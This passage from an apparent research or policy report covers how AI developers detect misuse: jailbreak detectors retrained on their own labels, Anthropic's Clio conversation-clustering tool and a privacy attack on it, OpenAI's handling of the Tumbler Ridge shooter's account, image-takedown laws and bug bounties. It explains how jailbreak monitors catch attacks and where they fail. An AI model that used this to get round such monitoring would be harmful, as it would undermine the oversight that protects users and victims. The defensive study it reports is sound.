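They then retrained the detector every week. The detector labelled each week's new requests as harmful or harmless, and the researchers added these labels to its training data without checking them. When they set the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels worked no better. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones by their similarity to old ones, and it could then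 learn how they differed.

Self-training may fail if a completely new kind of jailbreak appears, so the researchers built a second system. It takes a request that has produced a harmful answer and checks whether the suspected jailbreak also gets a model to answer other harmful questions. The system missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and flagged about 1% of harmless requests, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the first detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

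Real attackers may be harder to follow. The researchers simulated 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts by drawing from 76 jailbreaks on one website, using visitors' votes to guess which ones people would have used each day. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. Complaints on cybercrime forums about short-lived jailbreaks suggest that people now have to change them faster.

About one request in six in the dataset was a jailbreak, a far higher share than a developer would normally see. In the example above, the retrained detector would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, because its false-alarm rate is the same 0.1%.

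### Grouping conversations to find unexpected misuse

Classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. To find others, Anthropic built a tool that groups conversations by subject (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. Another model then gives each group a title and a short description.

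When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the tool discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Analysts can browse the remaining groups without reading anyone's conversations. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

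Grouping conversations can expose misuse that no single conversation would reveal. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also ran Clio after it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer, because it could not foresee every way people might abuse the new ability.

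Clio also showed where Anthropic's classifiers went wrong. They often flagged job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but missed many translations of sexually explicit text. In one group of role-play conversations with "sensitive themes", they flagged only 31%. These error estimates are approximate because the researchers used another model's judgement as the correct answer. Still, they show that false alarms cluster around certain harmless uses, so someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons every evening could easily trigger two.

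Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse. If each request in the earlier example were a separate conversation, a run of 100,000 would contain one harmful conversation on average, too few to form a group.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations, Anthropic (2026) reports. They received only grouped results. None of the teams was studying misuse, but some of the groups in the results concerned prohibited activities. Anthropic shared most of these but withheld or edited those that described how users had got round its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of each study. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive. According to its appendix, the samples left out business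 customers and people who reach the model through its programming interface, so the studies would have missed any misuse there.

### An alarm that did not reach the police

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed reports that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then examined the account, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the rules. The reviewers decided that it did not show the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led OpenAI to tell the police. Global News reports that OpenAI referred the account to the police only after the shooting, more than seven months after the ban.

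The classifier and the reviewers had therefore done much of their work, but OpenAI did not share the warning. Owen and Hayes write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations several times. O'Leary's letter doesn't describe what the shooter wrote, so it doesn't show whether the threshold was too high or the reviewers misapplied it. The letter also doesn't show that the shooter used ChatGPT to prepare the attack, so the logs may have contained a warning sign rather than misuse of the tool.

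Plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public. A ban can also make a dangerous person harder to monitor, since they may move to another account or another company's model.

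OpenAI says it had already loosened its criteria several months before the letter. Reviewers can now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the minister said OpenAI would also apply the new standard to cases it had already flagged. OpenAI did not confirm this.

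Lower thresholds would send more innocent people's conversations to the police. If a company passed on every alarm in the base-rate example, the police would receive about 105 false reports for each true one. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that a duty to report would encourage companies to monitor their users more closely and could soon extend to emails and text messages. Geist would instead require companies to publish their thresholds and the number of reports they send to the authorities each year. Outsiders could then debate the thresholds before a tragedy, but they would still need a way to check whether companies followed them.

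### Which harms companies have to report

American companies must report child abuse material, but federal law has no general equivalent for threats of violence. In Canada, CIPPIC, a legal clinic that works on internet policy, points out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, though it is less clear how that duty applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

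On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced a bill that would cover chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says chatbot companies would have to take "emergency measures in crisis situations" and publish safety plans. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* says they would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting. These requirements are close to what Geist proposed, and neither summary mentions a general duty to call the police.

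### What happens to victims' complaints

A victim's complaint can be a better warning than a classifier's alert, because it usually describes harm that has already happened. But platforms can fail to act on complaints, as X did with early ones about Grok. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested X's complaint system in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, the experiment that Fontana and colleagues cite. They generated nude images of 50 people who don't exist, posted them on X, and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright violations.

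| | Reported as non-consensual nudity | Reported as breach of copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Images X removed | 0 of 25 in three weeks | 25 of 25 within 25 hours |
| Accounts X suspended | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, temporarily |

The experiment was small and covered one platform, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. The researchers attribute the difference to the law. American copyright law requires platforms to remove material promptly after a valid notice, whereas in 2024 no federal law required them to remove intimate images of adults.

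Many victims can't use copyright to get an image removed. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so a woman may have no claim if somebody else took the picture used to make the fake. She also has to give her full name and address to make a claim.

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. Each violation can cost a company $53,088, according to Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026). Qiwei Li, who led the experiment, told Hindi that the law might correct the failure the experiment had documented, but that fast removals could also take down legitimate material. Victims still have to search for the images, report them and start again when copies appear elsewhere. Berkman Klein Center's *Mapping the Burden* calls the reporting systems opaque and inconsistent.

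Canada's bill would set a shorter, 24-hour limit, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to ban under-16s from social media*. A new commission would take up complaints that social media companies had not handled adequately.

Removing an image helps a developer learn about misuse only if somebody also records how the image was made. Victims usually complain to the platform that displays the image, but another company may have built the tool that made it. Platforms could ask victims whether they know which tool was involved, look for identifying marks in the file, and send developers weekly complaint totals. A jump from two complaints a week to forty would be worth investigating even if the developer never saw the images.

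### Public posts and forums

Monitoring public posts takes few resources. For their study of Grok, Fontana and colleagues collected about 60,000 conversations a day using roughly 3,000 requests to X's website, and analysed them on their own computers. X and xAI could have done the same with complete data. The researchers call for safeguards based on the whole conversation, because many users worked through a series of small edits. They also call for better complaint routes and independent audits.

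Forums require more judgement, because members use slang and often exaggerate. A developer could assign someone to read a short list of forums every day in the first weeks after a release, and less often later. The list might include the page where 4chan's role-play community rates new models. It should also cover Reddit and Discord, not just prompt-sharing websites, because in 2023 jailbreaks typically appeared on Reddit and Discord weeks before they reached those websites.

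A developer should read some forum threads at random as well as search for known terms, because the cybercrime study by Hughes and colleagues showed that searching alone isn't enough. It should also update its list of forums when one closes and its members move.

### Hotlines, shared databases and the law on testing

Companies already share information about known illegal files. They convert an image into a *hash*, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and compare it with a shared list. This lets them recognise a file without keeping a copy of it. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCMEC shares hashes of child abuse material. A similar database for terrorist material held more than 2.3 million hashes by early 2024, covering about 408,000 different items.

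Hashes are much less useful against generative AI, which can make a new image each time. Kelley and colleagues describe a day in 2023 when one viral meme led to a million reports to NCMEC. Its staff could cope only because software grouped the copies together. A million different AI images would be far harder to handle.

AI companies also need to tell one another about methods of misuse and offenders. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Lantern, a programme run by a group of technology companies, lets its members exchange signals about accounts that may be used to exploit children. Sharing this information could stop a banned user from moving to another service, but it could also spread one company's mistake to the others, so users need a way to appeal.

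Hotlines can tell developers which new kinds of child abuse material to look for, but developers can't freely test whether their models would produce it. American law makes it a crime to create or possess such material, with no general exception for safety tests, so developers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether a model refuses a written request when its image generator is switched off. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, including the IWF, to test models directly. Authorised testers could find weaknesses before offenders do, though the testing needs strict controls on who sees and keeps the results.

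### Where outsiders can report a flaw

An outsider who finds a weakness needs a way to report it privately. Bug bounties encourage this, but they haven't always covered misuse. OpenAI's first programme, which opened in April 2023, paid for conventional security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of dangerous subjects.

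Bounties work best for flaws that the finder can demonstrate without hurting anybody. They don't suit victims of sexual deepfakes, who need help rather than a prize, or hobbyists who would rather gain status by posting a jailbreak publicly.

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a report to one company may leave the others exposed. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a shared system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outsiders would file reports on a standard form, companies would promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith, and a coordinating body would pass each report to every company affected. Such a body might have helped Shen and colleagues, whose jailbreak findings drew little response.

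### Open-weight models and private chats

The developer of an open-weight model can still count downloads and watch the sites where people share add-ons. Misuse of Flux soon became visible on such sites. If the developer finds misuse there, it can warn others and change the next version.

Outsiders usually first learn of abuse in a private group chat when a member tells someone. Routine scanning would expose everyone's messages, and encryption often prevents it. Schools can make it easier for pupils to speak up by accepting anonymous reports and not punishing those who only received an image and reported it.

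An example with invented numbers shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose that, within a month, a particular misuse has a 50% chance of coming to light through a developer's logs, a 20% chance through forums and a 10% chance through complaints. If the channels work independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 64%.

For an open-weight model there are no logs, so the chance falls to 28%. If the users also talk only in a private chat and not on forums, only complaints remain, and the chance is 10%. A better complaint system would improve all three figures, including the last two, which better classifiers can't improve.

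### Privacy, cost and the risks of watching

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their work, so even grouped data can be sensitive. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

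Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but accepted that it posed a risk, and said it was exploring stronger filters and tighter access. An audit of the 2026 pilot by Imperial College London failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider the kind of attacker they describe, and that publishing grouped results gives outsiders more reason to try.

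They recommend formal guarantees of privacy, which a system called Urania provides. The usual guarantee is *differential privacy*, under which adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. This suits public reports on trends, but it can't help a developer find one dangerous user, because it is designed to hide the effect of any single conversation. Anthropic's safety investigations drop some of Clio's privacy protections and can link results to accounts, though only a few authorised employees may see those results. Developers should keep public reporting and safety investigations separate and tell users about both.

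Cost is a weaker objection for large developers because Clio could group 100,000 conversations for about $49. Human review costs much more, but developers can concentrate it on risky features, such as editing strangers' photographs, and on repeat offenders, like the few accounts behind much of the Grok abuse. Small companies may need shared tools, and the operators of nudify services don't want to detect misuse, however little it costs.

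Monitoring children is also difficult because a victim and an offender may use the same words. A girl who asks a chatbot what to do about a fake nude could trigger the same classifier as the boy who made it. If the alert went straight to her school or the police, she might not ask for help again. Developers should therefore offer the child support first, and have a trained person review the conversation before anyone contacts the authorities. Schools can collect and count reports from pupils without searching everyone's phones.

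Joining closed groups under a false identity can expose abuse that no other channel reveals. The Korean activist Won Eun-ji helped the police catch two men this way, but it took nearly two years, too slow for an early warning. The observer may have to deceive people, view illegal images or take part to seem convincing, and members who discover an intruder will probably move somewhere more secretive. Developers should stick to forums that anyone can read and leave closed groups to the police and to hotlines with legal permission. They will learn of some abuses later as a result, which makes it more important that victims' complaints reach someone who can act on them.
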